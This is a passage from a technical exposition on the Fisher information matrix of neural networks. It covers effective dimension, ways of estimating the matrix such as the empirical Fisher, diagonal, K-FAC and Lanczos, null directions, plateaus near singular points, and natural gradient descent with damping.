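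The architecture explains most of the eigenvalues near zero. In Kühn and Rosenow's comparison, approximate symmetries of the architecture account for 383,232 weak directions, and low-variance inputs account for another 26,748. The data have more influence on the remaining eigenvalues, including how steeply they fall.

### Counting directions on a chosen scale

An effective dimension counts the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a chosen scale. Yang and colleagues used a hard threshold that decreases as the number of training examples grows. They applied it to the eigenvalues of an approximate Hessian for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 0.8 million parameters, and counted 2,429 directions, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Such counts appear in bounds on generalisation error.

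A hard threshold treats two nearly equal eigenvalues differently if they fall on either side of it. The smoothed effective dimension avoids this by giving each eigenvalue a weight between 0 and 1:

$$N(\alpha)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

The weight is close to 1 if $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\alpha$, one half if they are equal, and close to 0 if $\lambda_i$ is much smaller. A null direction contributes nothing at any positive $\alpha$. For a matrix with five eigenvalues, the contributions at two scales are:

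| Eigenvalue | Contribution at $\alpha=1$ | Contribution at $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.51** | **3.40** |

The rank is 4, but the effective dimension is 1.51 at $\alpha=1$ and 3.40 at $\alpha=0.01$. The effective dimension depends much less on the scale $\alpha$ if the spectrum has a wide gap. For the eigenvalues 10, 10, 0.0001 and 0.0001, it is 1.82 at $\alpha=1$ and 2.02 at $\alpha=0.01$.

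### The output spectra of language models

The same count applies to the Fisher metric on a language model's outputs, which is much smaller than the one on its parameters. At each step, the model turns a hidden vector $h$ into a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) by taking the inner product of $h$ with that token's read-out vector. If $W$ has the read-out vectors as its rows, pulling the softmax metric back to $h$ gives

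$$H=W^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W.$$

This is the covariance of the read-out vectors of tokens drawn from the predicted distribution. Its eigenvalues measure how much small changes in $h$ alter the prediction, with the parameters held fixed.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured these spectra in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after putting the read-out vectors in standard coordinates. From the 2nd to the 80th, the eigenvalues were roughly inversely proportional to their position in the list, so the 80th was about 40 times smaller than the 2nd. This decline is much gentler than in the sum of exponentials. If 80 eigenvalues followed the rule $\lambda_k=1/k$ exactly, the effective dimension would be 21.5 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 58.6 at $\alpha=0.01$.

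Picozzi predicted the spectrum without computing eigenvalues. The method multiplies each token's probability by the squared distance of its read-out vector from the average read-out vector, then sorts the results. These values should approximate the eigenvalues well if, for the tokens that contribute most, the differences from the average are nearly perpendicular to one another. In nine models from five other families, the predictions for the 8th to the 32nd eigenvalue were typically within a factor of 1.15 to 1.23 of the measured values.

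These spectra do not show how many of a language model's parameter directions are weak. $H$ has one eigenvalue per entry of the hidden vector $h$, so at most a few thousand in models of this size, while the parameters number up to billions. Many different parameter changes can produce the same change in $h$, and $H$ does not distinguish between them.

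## Estimating the Fisher matrix of a large network

The Fisher matrix of a network with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 4 exabytes, whereas the parameters themselves take 4 gigabytes. Even the digit recogniser with 55,050 parameters has a matrix of 3 billion entries, which would take 12 gigabytes. Researchers therefore use substitutes that keep only part of the matrix. Some introduce null directions that the true matrix does not have, and others miss real ones.

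### Exact and sampled labels

The Fisher matrix is an average over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. For a classifier, one can compute this average exactly by taking the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for each of the $C$ classes, weighting its outer product by the predicted probability of that class, and adding the results. This takes $C$ backward passes per input, one for each gradient. That is manageable for ten classes, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 passes for every position in a text.

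A method that needs less computation draws one label from the predicted distribution and computes the gradient for that label only. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average is exactly $F$. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, found that one sampled label per input was enough for training. Some implementations take the most likely label instead, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that this fails completely in Gaussian regression, because the most likely value is the network's own output and the score is therefore always zero.

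Sampling is least reliable when predictions are confident. Suppose a two-class classifier with a single output gives one class probability 0.99. The squared score with respect to the output is 0.0001 in 99 draws out of 100 and 0.98 in the other. Its average is the correct 0.0099, but its standard deviation is about ten times as large. Averaging over about 9,700 such inputs would reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the true value. Sun shows that this relative error grows without limit as the predictions approach certainty.

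### The empirical Fisher matrix

The so-called empirical Fisher matrix replaces the sampled label with the training label $y_n$:

$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\nabla\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\;\nabla\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)^\top.$$

The empirical Fisher matrix $\tilde F$ takes its labels from the data and not from the network's predictions, so it is not a sampling estimate of $F$. Karakida and colleagues use "empirical" differently, for a Fisher matrix that averages over a finite set of inputs but still takes the exact expectation over the network's outputs. In that sense any Fisher matrix computed from a data set is empirical, and the objections to $\tilde F$ do not apply to it.

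In regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, $\tilde F$ multiplies each input's contribution to $F$ by the squared residual. For the product model $y=abx$ with one input $x=1$ and target $t$, this gives $\tilde F=(ab-t)^2F$. At $a=2$, $b=1$, the eigenvalues of $F$ are 5 and 0. If $t=3$, $\tilde F$ has the same eigenvalues, and if $t=12$, its larger eigenvalue is 500. If $t=2$, the fit is perfect and $\tilde F$ is zero, so every direction looks null. Yet $F$ equals the Hessian of the loss in this case, and the loss has curvature 5 in the stiff direction.

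In classification, both matrices shrink as the network's predicted probability for the correct class approaches 1, but $\tilde F$ shrinks faster. With two classes and probability $p$ on the correct one, the contribution to $F$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the contribution to $\tilde F$ to $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.99$, the contribution to $\tilde F$ is 99 times smaller.

When the model fits the data poorly, $\tilde F$ can send training the wrong way. One example is fitting a line $c+mx$ to the points $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$, starting from $c=m=0$. A natural gradient step with learning rate 1 gives $c=-2$, $m=3$, which fits both points exactly. The same step with $\tilde F$ in place of $F$ gives $c=1.75$, $m=-0.75$, a falling line that predicts 1 and 0.25 at these points. The two steps are 147 degrees apart. In this example, the natural gradient changes each prediction by its error, whereas $\tilde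 F$ changes it by the reciprocal of its error, so the point with an error of 4 gets a correction of 0.25. Making both targets ten times larger would make the natural gradient step ten times longer but the step with $\tilde F$ ten times shorter.

Kunstner and colleagues found both problems when training linear models on real data. On the Boston regression data set, the two update directions were sometimes almost opposite. On a breast cancer data set, the direction was right but the step sizes were poor. On a third data set, $\tilde F$ worked well.

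Defenders of $\tilde F$ argue that the true labels resemble samples from the model once the model fits well. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this holds only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. A large network may meet the first condition, but it often fails the second because it can fit its training labels almost perfectly. The gradient for each training example, and therefore $\tilde F$, is then close to zero.

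The empirical Fisher matrix $\tilde F$ remains in use, partly because training already produces gradients for the true labels. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides each step by the square root of that average. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses the average as an estimate of the Fisher diagonal. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that optimisers like Adam may work because they adapt to noise instead of curvature. $\tilde F$ equals the covariance of the single-example gradients plus the outer product of their mean, so dividing by it shortens steps in noisy directions.

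### Keeping only the diagonal

The diagonal of the Fisher matrix has one entry per parameter, so it takes 4 gigabytes for a billion parameters. Each entry measures how fast the predictions change when only that parameter changes. The diagonal discards all information about how the effects of different parameters combine.

One of the main uses of the Fisher diagonal is elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on new tasks without losing old ones. It adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_{ii}(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, so that parameters important to the old tasks move less. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways of computing $F_{ii}$ on CIFAR-10 photographs split into five tasks. The average final accuracy was 69.5 per cent without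 the penalty, 84.9 with the penalty and the exact diagonal, 83.8 with sampled labels and 83.3 with true labels. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so the differences between the last three results are much less certain than the benefit of the penalty.

Popular software libraries use an even cruder version, which sums the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. This version reached 83.4 per cent. On an easier digit task, its best penalty strength was orders of magnitude larger than that for the exact diagonal. The exact diagonal, computed on only 500 images, reached 84.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and took no longer to run than the batched version. Van de Ven therefore recommends trying fewer inputs before approximating the labels.

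Papers do not always specify which diagonal they use. For example, *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) computes its "diagonal Fisher" with the labels in the data set.

### K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, keeps interactions between the weights of the same layer. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering a layer, with an extra 1 for the bias, and $g$ the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The derivative with respect to the weight matrix is $ga^\top$. Stacking its columns into one vector gives the Kronecker product $a\otimes g$, which consists of each entry of $a$ times the whole of $g$. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix is therefore

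$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes G.$$

The approximation treats products of two activations as statistically independent of products of two gradients. Martens and Grosse do not expect this independence to hold exactly under any realistic conditions, but they found that the approximation captured the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix in a small digit classifier.

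A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $G$ together have only 33.6 million. The inverse of $A\otimes G$ is $A^{-1}\otimes G^{-1}$, so one only needs to invert the two small matrices. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, list uses of KFAC beyond training, including pruning, merging networks and tracing predictions back to training examples.

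Null directions of $A$ and $G$ produce null directions of the block. For a change $X$ in the weight matrix, $A\otimes G$ maps the stacked columns of $X$ to those of $GXA^\top$. If $Ac=0$, then $X=uc^\top$ is null for every vector $u$, and if $Gr=0$, then $X=ru^\top$ is null for every $u$. Since $Ac=0$ means that $c\cdot a=0$ on every input, the block keeps the null directions that come from linearly dependent activations, such as those of always-black pixels. In the last layer of a softmax classifier, the entries of $g=e_y-p$ sum to zero, so $G$ assigns length zero to equal shifts of all the logits.

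These directions are also null in the exact Fisher matrix, because the log-probability changes along $X$ at the rate $g^\top Xa$, which is zero in both cases. K-FAC with exact $A$ and $G$ therefore adds no false null directions, but it can remove real ones. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. On 60 per cent of the data $a=(1,0)$ and $g=\pm(1,0)$, and on the rest $a=(0,1)$ and $g=\pm(0,1)$. The exact block is diagonal with entries 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.4, because only two of the four weights affect the log-probability. The K-FAC block is diagonal with entries 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so it has no null directions.

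EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes G$ but re-estimates the eigenvalues, which takes one more pass over the data (*Under the Influence*, 2026). In this example, it recovers the exact block. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) uses EK-FAC for networks too large for the full matrix, but notes that the method still ignores interactions between layers.

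The interactions between layers can be large. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) multiplied random vectors by the Hessian of a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, with and without the blocks that connect different layers. Leaving out these blocks changed the result by 94 per cent of its size on average. The error for the Fisher matrix may differ, because the Hessian contains a term that K-FAC does not try to approximate.

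### Finding eigenvalues without storing the matrix

One can multiply a vector $v$ by the Fisher matrix without forming the matrix. One computes the output change $Jv$, applies the output metric, and then multiplies by $J^\top$ by passing the result backward through the network. This takes an amount of computation comparable to a few gradient computations.

The Lanczos algorithm estimates eigenvalues from such products. It starts with a random unit vector, multiplies it by the matrix, subtracts the result's components along the two most recent vectors, rescales the remainder to unit length and repeats. After $m$ steps, the coefficients from the subtractions and rescalings form an $m\times m$ matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of those of the large matrix. The extreme eigenvalues converge first if wide gaps separate them from the rest. Repeating the procedure from several random vectors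 also estimates the overall distribution of eigenvalues.

Several recent experiments applied the Lanczos algorithm to the Hessian. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), ten steps were enough to find nine outlying eigenvalues. The eigenvectors were less certain, because the space they spanned when computed from 128 images was tilted by an average of 24 degrees from the space computed from 512. Granziol and Juarev ran ten steps on a language model with 120 billion parameters, and each step took as much computation as two gradient passes. They warn that rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality, which produces "ghost" copies of eigenvalues. One remedy is to store all the vectors and restore their orthogonality at every step. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) did this for 1,200 steps, which required a lot of memory.

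Lanczos is much less useful for counting null directions. Large networks have many eigenvalues that are numerically indistinguishable from zero (*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, 2026). Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about $10^{-7}$, so if the largest eigenvalue is 688, as in the wide ReLU network described earlier, rounding can obscure eigenvalues below about 0.0001, and Lanczos then can't separate null directions from very weak ones.

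### Sun's bounds and random signs

For classifiers, Sun derives bounds on the Fisher matrix from the much smaller output metric $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Dropping the term $-pp^\top$ can only lengthen an output change, while keeping only the $k$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, with their eigenvectors $v_i$, can only shorten it. Pulling all three metrics back through the same Jacobian preserves their order, so for every parameter step $d$

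$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top Jd)^2\Big]\;\le\;d^\top Fd\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y}p_y\,(Jd)_y^2\Big].$$

The lower bound is exact if $k=C-1$. In the classifier with logits $(abx+c,\;dx+c,\;c)$, at $x=1$, $a=b=1$ and $c=d=0$, the output metric has eigenvalues 0.366, 0.212 and 0. With $k=1$, the diagonal entries are:

| Parameter | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
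| $a$ | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.576 |
| $b$ | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.576 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $d$ | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.212 |

The upper bound gives $c$ a squared length of 1, although raising $c$ never changes the predictions. The lower bound has rank 1, while $F$ has rank 2, so it adds a false null direction. As predictions become confident, the lower bound's error goes to zero, but the upper bound's error may not. For example, at $a=b=3$, the exact entry for $a$ is 0.0022, while the upper bound gives 9.0.

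Sun also constructs an unbiased estimate from random signs. For each input and class, let $\xi_{xy}$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others, and define

$$h(\theta)=\sum_x\sum_y\sqrt{p_y(x)}\;\xi_{xy}\,\log p(y\mid x,\theta).$$

One then computes the gradient $u=\nabla h$, treating the square roots as constants, and uses $uu^\top$ as the estimate. Multiplying out $uu^\top$ gives a term for every pair of input-class combinations. Terms that pair two different combinations average to zero, because their signs multiply to $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The expected value of $uu^\top$ is therefore the sum of the terms that pair a combination with itself, whose signs always multiply to 1. This sum is the Fisher matrix, summed over inputs instead of averaged. Hutchinson used the same trick to estimate the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries.

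The estimate takes one backward pass per batch, whereas estimates from sampled labels usually take one per input because they square each gradient separately. Sun proves that the estimate of each diagonal entry has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt2$ times the entry's true value, however confident the predictions are. This bound covers only the randomness from the signs, with the inputs held fixed. Summing the estimates from 128 similar batches would reduce the bound to about 12.5 per cent of the true total.

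Sun tested the method on language, image and speech classifiers, using 128 batches of 64 inputs and computing the exact diagonal for comparison. The table gives the average error of a diagonal entry relative to its true value. Sun also estimated both bounds with random signs, taking $k=1$ for the lower bound.

| Task (number of classes) | True labels | Random signs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
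| Sentiment (2) | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 341 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14) | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Textual inference (3) | 53.9 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 8.36 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 (100) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet-B0 (100) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Spoken commands (12) | 56.8 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 7.40 |

The random-sign estimate had an error between 0.11 and 0.22 and took about as long to compute as the estimate from the true labels. The lower bound was most accurate on sentiment and inference, where the networks were already fine-tuned, and inaccurate on photographs, where the last layer had random weights. With 100 roughly equal probabilities, the output metric has 99 similar eigenvalues, and the bound keeps only one. Because the table averages ratios, parameters with very small true entries can account for much of the largest errors.

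### False and hidden null directions

Exact labels, sampled labels, true labels and Sun's random signs all give estimates that are sums of outer products of scores. A null direction $v$ of the Fisher matrix stays null in all of these estimates, because $v\cdot\nabla\log p$ is zero for every input and output. The estimates can also have false null directions, because their rank cannot exceed the number of independent scores. A ReLU network with the shape of the digit recogniser has 193 null directions from its architecture. With exact labels, 1,000 images give a rank of at most 9,000, so at least 46,050 directions look null. With one sampled or true label per image, at least 54,050 do. A single random-sign estimate has rank 1, so 55,049 directions look null.

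The estimate would need at least 6,096 images to have no null directions beyond the 193 architectural ones if the expectation over labels were computed exactly, or 54,857 with one label per image. One can check whether a suspected null direction is false by measuring how much moving the parameters along it changes the predictions on inputs left out of the estimate.

The exact diagonal has the opposite fault of missing some null directions, because a null direction that combines several parameters can leave every diagonal entry positive. A zero entry $F_{ii}$ does indicate a real null direction for the inputs used, since changing $\theta_i$ alone has no first-order effect on the predictions. In one of Sun's language models, many diagonal entries for the word-embedding layer were exactly zero because the corresponding words did not occur in the data.

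The product model shows how this happens. At $a=2$, $b=1$, the Fisher matrix and its diagonal are

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{diag}(F)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

$F$ has rank 1 and null direction $(2,-1)$. The diagonal matrix has rank 2 and gives the unit vector in that direction a squared length of $(4\cdot1+1\cdot4)/5=1.6$. For a step of length 0.1 it predicts a divergence of 0.008, a thousand times the true value of 0.000008. Changing $a$ or $b$ alone changes the product, but the two changes can cancel, and only the off-diagonal entries account for this.

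K-FAC has the same error if it omits the blocks between layers. The weights $a$ and $b$ belong to different layers, so each gets its own single-entry block, which gives the same diagonal matrix. Rescaling a ReLU unit also combines weights from two layers, as does the exchange between an attention head's value and output matrices. Layer-by-layer K-FAC therefore usually misses all 128 rescalings in a network shaped like the digit recogniser, and all 4,096 null directions of an attention head of dimension 64.

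## How singular points slow learning, and what natural gradient does about it

When two tanh units have the same incoming weights, the Fisher matrix has extra null directions, and gradient descent can spend thousands of steps near such a singular point while the loss hardly falls. Researchers call this a plateau. In 2006 Amari and colleagues described plateaus as ubiquitous in networks trained by backpropagation, attributed them to singular points, and argued that natural gradient avoids them. Later work confirmed the mechanism in very small networks but found that it needs special conditions that most large networks don't meet.

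### Two hidden units and one output

Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, analysed the smallest network with this kind of singular point. It has $n$ inputs, two hidden units and one output with Gaussian noise of variance 1:

$$f(x)=v_1\,\varphi(w_1\cdot x)+v_2\,\varphi(w_2\cdot x).$$

The activation $\varphi$ is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. If $w_1=w_2=w$, the output is $(v_1+v_2)\,\varphi(w\cdot x)$, so data can determine only the sum of the output weights, not their individual values. For example, the pairs $(v_1,v_2)=(1,1)$, $(0.5,\,1.5)$ and $(3,-1)$ all give $2\varphi(w\cdot x)$. The network also computes this function if one output weight is zero and the other unit has incoming weights $w$ and output weight 2.

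Amari and colleagues describe the neighbourhood of these points with new coordinates:

$$w=\frac{v_1w_1+v_2w_2}{v_1+v_2},\qquad v=v_1+v_2,\qquad u=w_2-w_1,\qquad z=\frac{v_2-v_1}{v_1+v_2}.$$

Here $v$ is the total output weight and $w$ is the average incoming weight vector. $u$ measures how far apart the two units are, and $z$ measures how unevenly the output weight is split between them. The three pairs above have $z=0$, $0.5$ and $-2$. If the output weights have the same sign, $|z|<1$; if they have opposite signs, $|z|>1$; and if one of them is zero, $z=\pm1$.

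For a given $w$ and $v$, the parameters that compute $v\varphi(w\cdot x)$ form a line, on which $u=0$ and $z$ is arbitrary, and two walls, on which $z=\pm1$ and $u$ is arbitrary. Near the singular line, a Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x)=v\,\varphi(w\cdot x)+\frac v8\,(1-z^2)\,\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)^2+O(|u|^3).$$

There is no term linear in $u$, so on the line neither $u$ nor $z$ changes the function to first order, and the Fisher matrix has $n+1$ null directions among $2n+2$ parameters.

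### Why training lingers and then escapes

Let $e(x)$ be the target minus the output. Under ordinary gradient descent, $w$ and $v$ change quickly and soon settle at the best fit that a single hidden unit can achieve. The gap and the split then move much more slowly. With $w$ and $v$ held at their settled values, an approximation that agrees with simulations, they follow

$$\dot u=\frac{\eta}{2}\,v\,(1-z^2)\,Hu,\qquad \dot z=-\frac{\eta}{4v}\,z\,(z^2+3)\,u^\top Hu,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\,\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big],$$

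where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the dot means the rate of change per step. The gap changes at a speed proportional to $|u|$ and the split at a speed proportional to $|u|^2$, so both come almost to a stop near the line.

With one input, $H$ is a number. Suppose $vH$ is negative, so that adding a positive multiple of $v\varphi''(wx)x^2$ to the output would raise the loss. If the output weights have the same sign ($|z|<1$), opening a gap adds such a multiple, so gradient descent closes the gap and this part of the line attracts. If they have opposite signs ($|z|>1$), opening a gap adds a negative multiple, which lowers the loss, so the gap grows and this part repels. If $vH$ is positive, the two parts exchange roles. The loss curvature along $u$ also changes sign at $z=\pm1$. The Fisher matrix gives $u$ length zero on the line, so this curvature comes entirely from the residual term of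 the Hessian, which equals $-\tfrac v4(1-z^2)H$.

To see how long this can take, let $v=1$, $H=-0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, and start at $z=0.5$ with a gap of 0.1. The gap halves about every 185 steps. The split drifts towards the exit at $z=1$, but it slows as the gap closes and stops at about $z=0.505$. On the repelling side, at $z=1.5$, a gap would double about every 111 steps.

Whether a run gets stuck depends on the size of the gap when it arrives. Dividing one equation by the other eliminates $H$ and gives the shape of the paths:

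$$|u|^2=\frac43\,v^2\log\frac{(z^2+3)^2}{|z|}+\text{constant}.$$

A run that starts from $z=0.9$ with $v=1$ and $vH$ negative ends on the line if its initial gap is below about 0.103. If the gap is larger, $z$ reaches 1 first and the run escapes.

A run on the attracting part is not at a minimum, because parameters on the repelling part give the same function and the loss can fall from there. The run cannot reach the repelling part under the averaged equations. But in real training each step uses a random sample of the data, and Amari and colleagues argue that this noise makes $z$ wander along the line until it passes $\pm1$ and the gap starts to grow. They call the singular region a Milnor attractor because it draws in a set of starting points with positive volume, although some points arbitrarily close to it move away.

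With several inputs, $H$ is a matrix. If it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the gap grows in some directions on every part of the line except $z=\pm1$, so no part is attracting. Amari and colleagues expect that in many cases all the eigenvalues have the same sign, because $-vH$ plus a part of the Fisher matrix must be positive definite at the best one-unit fit. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that $-vH$ is positive definite.

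Training is also slow if the target function needs only one hidden unit, because the optimum then lies on the line. The error and $H$ both shrink in proportion to $|u|^2$, so the speed of $u$ is proportional to $|u|^3$. As a result, $|u|^2$ falls as $1/t$ and the loss as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Each hundredfold reduction in the loss therefore multiplies the total number of steps by ten, whereas near an ordinary minimum the loss falls by a constant factor per step.

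### Steepest descent in Fisher length

The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures the length of a step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss. Among all steps $d$ with the same Euclidean length, the one that lowers the loss most to first order is a multiple of $-g$. Among all steps with the same Fisher length, so that $d^\top Fd$ is fixed, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires $Fd$ to be a multiple of $-g$. The natural gradient step is therefore

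$$d=-\eta\,F^{-1}g.$$

The natural gradient step is longer than the ordinary gradient step in weak directions and shorter in stiff ones. For a single unit with output $\varphi(w\cdot x)$ and standard Gaussian inputs, Amari and colleagues calculate the Fisher matrix explicitly. Its eigenvalue along $w$ is smaller than the others by a factor of $1+2|w|^2$. At $|w|=3$ this factor is 19. The unit is then saturated on most inputs, so lengthening $w$ further hardly changes its output. Natural gradient compensates by scaling the ordinary gradient's component along $w$ by 19 times as much as its components perpendicular to $w$.

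Near the singular line, the difference between the two methods is clearest in the case of one input. To second order, the output depends on the gap and the split only through $\tau=(1-z^2)u^2$:

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\tau\,a(x),\qquad a(x)=\frac v8\,\varphi''(wx)\,x^2.$$

Here $f_0$ is the best one-unit fit. Let $c=\mathbb{E}[(f^*-f_0)\,a]/\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ be the value of $\tau$ that fits the target $f^*$ best. The loss has slope $-\mathbb{E}[a^2](c-\tau)$ with respect to $\tau$, and the Fisher entry for $\tau$ is $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, so the two methods give

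$$\dot\tau=8\eta\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(1-z^2)\,\tau\,(c-\tau)\ \text{ (ordinary)},\qquad \dot\tau=\eta\,(c-\tau)\ \text{ (natural)}.$$

When $vH$ is negative, so is $c$. If a network's output weights have the same sign, $\tau$ starts positive and must pass through zero to reach the optimum. Under ordinary gradient descent, the speed of $\tau$ contains the factor $\tau$, so it stops at zero. Natural gradient cancels this factor, and $\tau$ passes through zero at speed $\eta|c|$. If the optimum is on the line, $c=0$, and $\tau$ decays exponentially under natural gradient but as $1/t$ under ordinary gradient descent.

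The full analysis by Amari and colleagues adds a third-order coordinate and the direction of $u$, and reaches the same conclusion assuming a certain matrix of averages is invertible. They call these blow-down coordinates because the whole singular region maps to a single point.

For $\tau$ to change steadily at fixed $z$, the gap must change at the rate $\dot\tau/\big(2(1-z^2)u\big)$, which grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero. A real optimiser takes steps of finite size, so it can overshoot when this rate is large. On the line itself, $F$ has no inverse, and at the best one-unit fit the gradient is also zero. Multiplying a zero gradient by any matrix gives zero, so a run that starts exactly there stays there.

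### When the Fisher matrix has no inverse

Most networks have null directions at every setting of the weights, so natural gradient needs a substitute for $F^{-1}$. The usual choice is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse $F^+$. It has the same eigenvectors as $F$, replaces each non-zero eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1/\lambda$, and leaves the zero eigenvalues unchanged.

For squared error on $N$ training outputs, let $J$ be the stacked Jacobian and $r$ the vector of targets minus outputs. Then $F=\tfrac1NJ^\top J$ and $g=-\tfrac1NJ^\top r$, and the step and its first-order effect on the outputs are

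$$d=-\eta F^+g=\eta\,J^+r,\qquad Jd=\eta\,JJ^+r.$$

The matrix $JJ^+$ projects a vector orthogonally onto the set of output changes that small parameter steps can produce. Natural gradient therefore moves the outputs as directly towards the targets as small parameter steps allow. An invertible change of coordinates with derivative matrix $A$ replaces $J$ with $JA$, which can produce the same output changes, so the projection and the effect on the outputs stay the same.

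Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, proved this for any metric on the outputs and any smooth invertible change of parameters. They also showed that the parameter step itself depends on the coordinates, which they consider harmless because performance depends only on the function.

The product model $y=abx$ with $x=1$ and target $t$ illustrates both results. Its pseudo-inverse step is

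$$d=\eta\,\frac{t-ab}{a^2+b^2}\,(b,a).$$

At $a=2$, $b=1$ with target 3, the step is $\eta\,(0.2,\,0.4)$, which raises the product by $\eta$ to first order. If we measure $b$ in units ten times as large, so that $b=10\beta$, then repeat the calculation in $(a,\beta)$ and convert back, we get the step $\eta\,(0.0025,\,0.4988)$. This also raises the product by $\eta$, because it differs from the first step by a multiple of the null direction $(2,-1)$.

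The result requires a smooth invertible map between the two sets of coordinates. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that without one, the step can depend on how the parameters encode the function. Their simplest case is a curve that crosses itself. Two parameter values give the crossing point, but changing the first moves the model only along one branch, and changing the second moves it only along the other. Neural networks behave similarly where equivalent parameter vectors have different functional dimensions. For example, two settings of a small ReLU network both compute $\sigma(x-2)$, but one has functional dimension 2 and the other 3, so the projection keeps a different set of changes at each. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) calls natural gradient in an over-parametrised model "nearly" invariant for a related reason. It gives the same change as in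 another parametrisation, except for a projection that may remove some components.

### Damping and noise in weak directions

The natural gradient step divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of $F$ by the corresponding eigenvalue, so it also amplifies gradient errors along directions with small eigenvalues. If the labels follow the network's predicted distribution, the gradient on one example has mean zero and covariance $F$. On a batch of $B$ examples, its component along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda/B}$, which becomes $1/\sqrt{\lambda B}$ after dividing by $\lambda$. With $B=100$, the noise in the step is 0.01 times the learning rate for $\lambda=100$, but 10 times the learning rate for $\lambda=0.0001$.

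The noise is larger in weak directions, but the predictions are less sensitive to them, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each non-null direction adds $\eta^2/B$ to the expected squared Fisher length of the noise, whatever its eigenvalue. The total is $\eta^2\operatorname{rank}(F)/B$, and most of it comes from weak directions because most directions are weak. A ReLU network with the shape of the 55,050-parameter digit recogniser has up to 54,857 non-null directions, so with batches of 100 the total is up to $549\,\eta^2$.

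Damping limits this noise by adding a positive number $\delta$ to every eigenvalue:

$$d=-\eta\,(F+\delta I)^{-1}g.$$

This is almost the natural gradient step where $\lambda$ is much larger than $\delta$, and almost ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta/\delta$ where $\lambda$ is much smaller. In the example, $\delta=0.01$ reduces the noise for $\lambda=0.0001$ from 10 to about 0.1 and hardly affects the stiff direction. The squared Fisher length of the noise becomes $\tfrac{\eta^2}{B}\sum_i\lambda_i^2/(\lambda_i+\delta)^2$, which is at most $\eta^2/B$ times the smoothed effective dimension at the scale $\delta$. Damping also makes the matrix invertible, so the pseudo-inverse is unnecessary.

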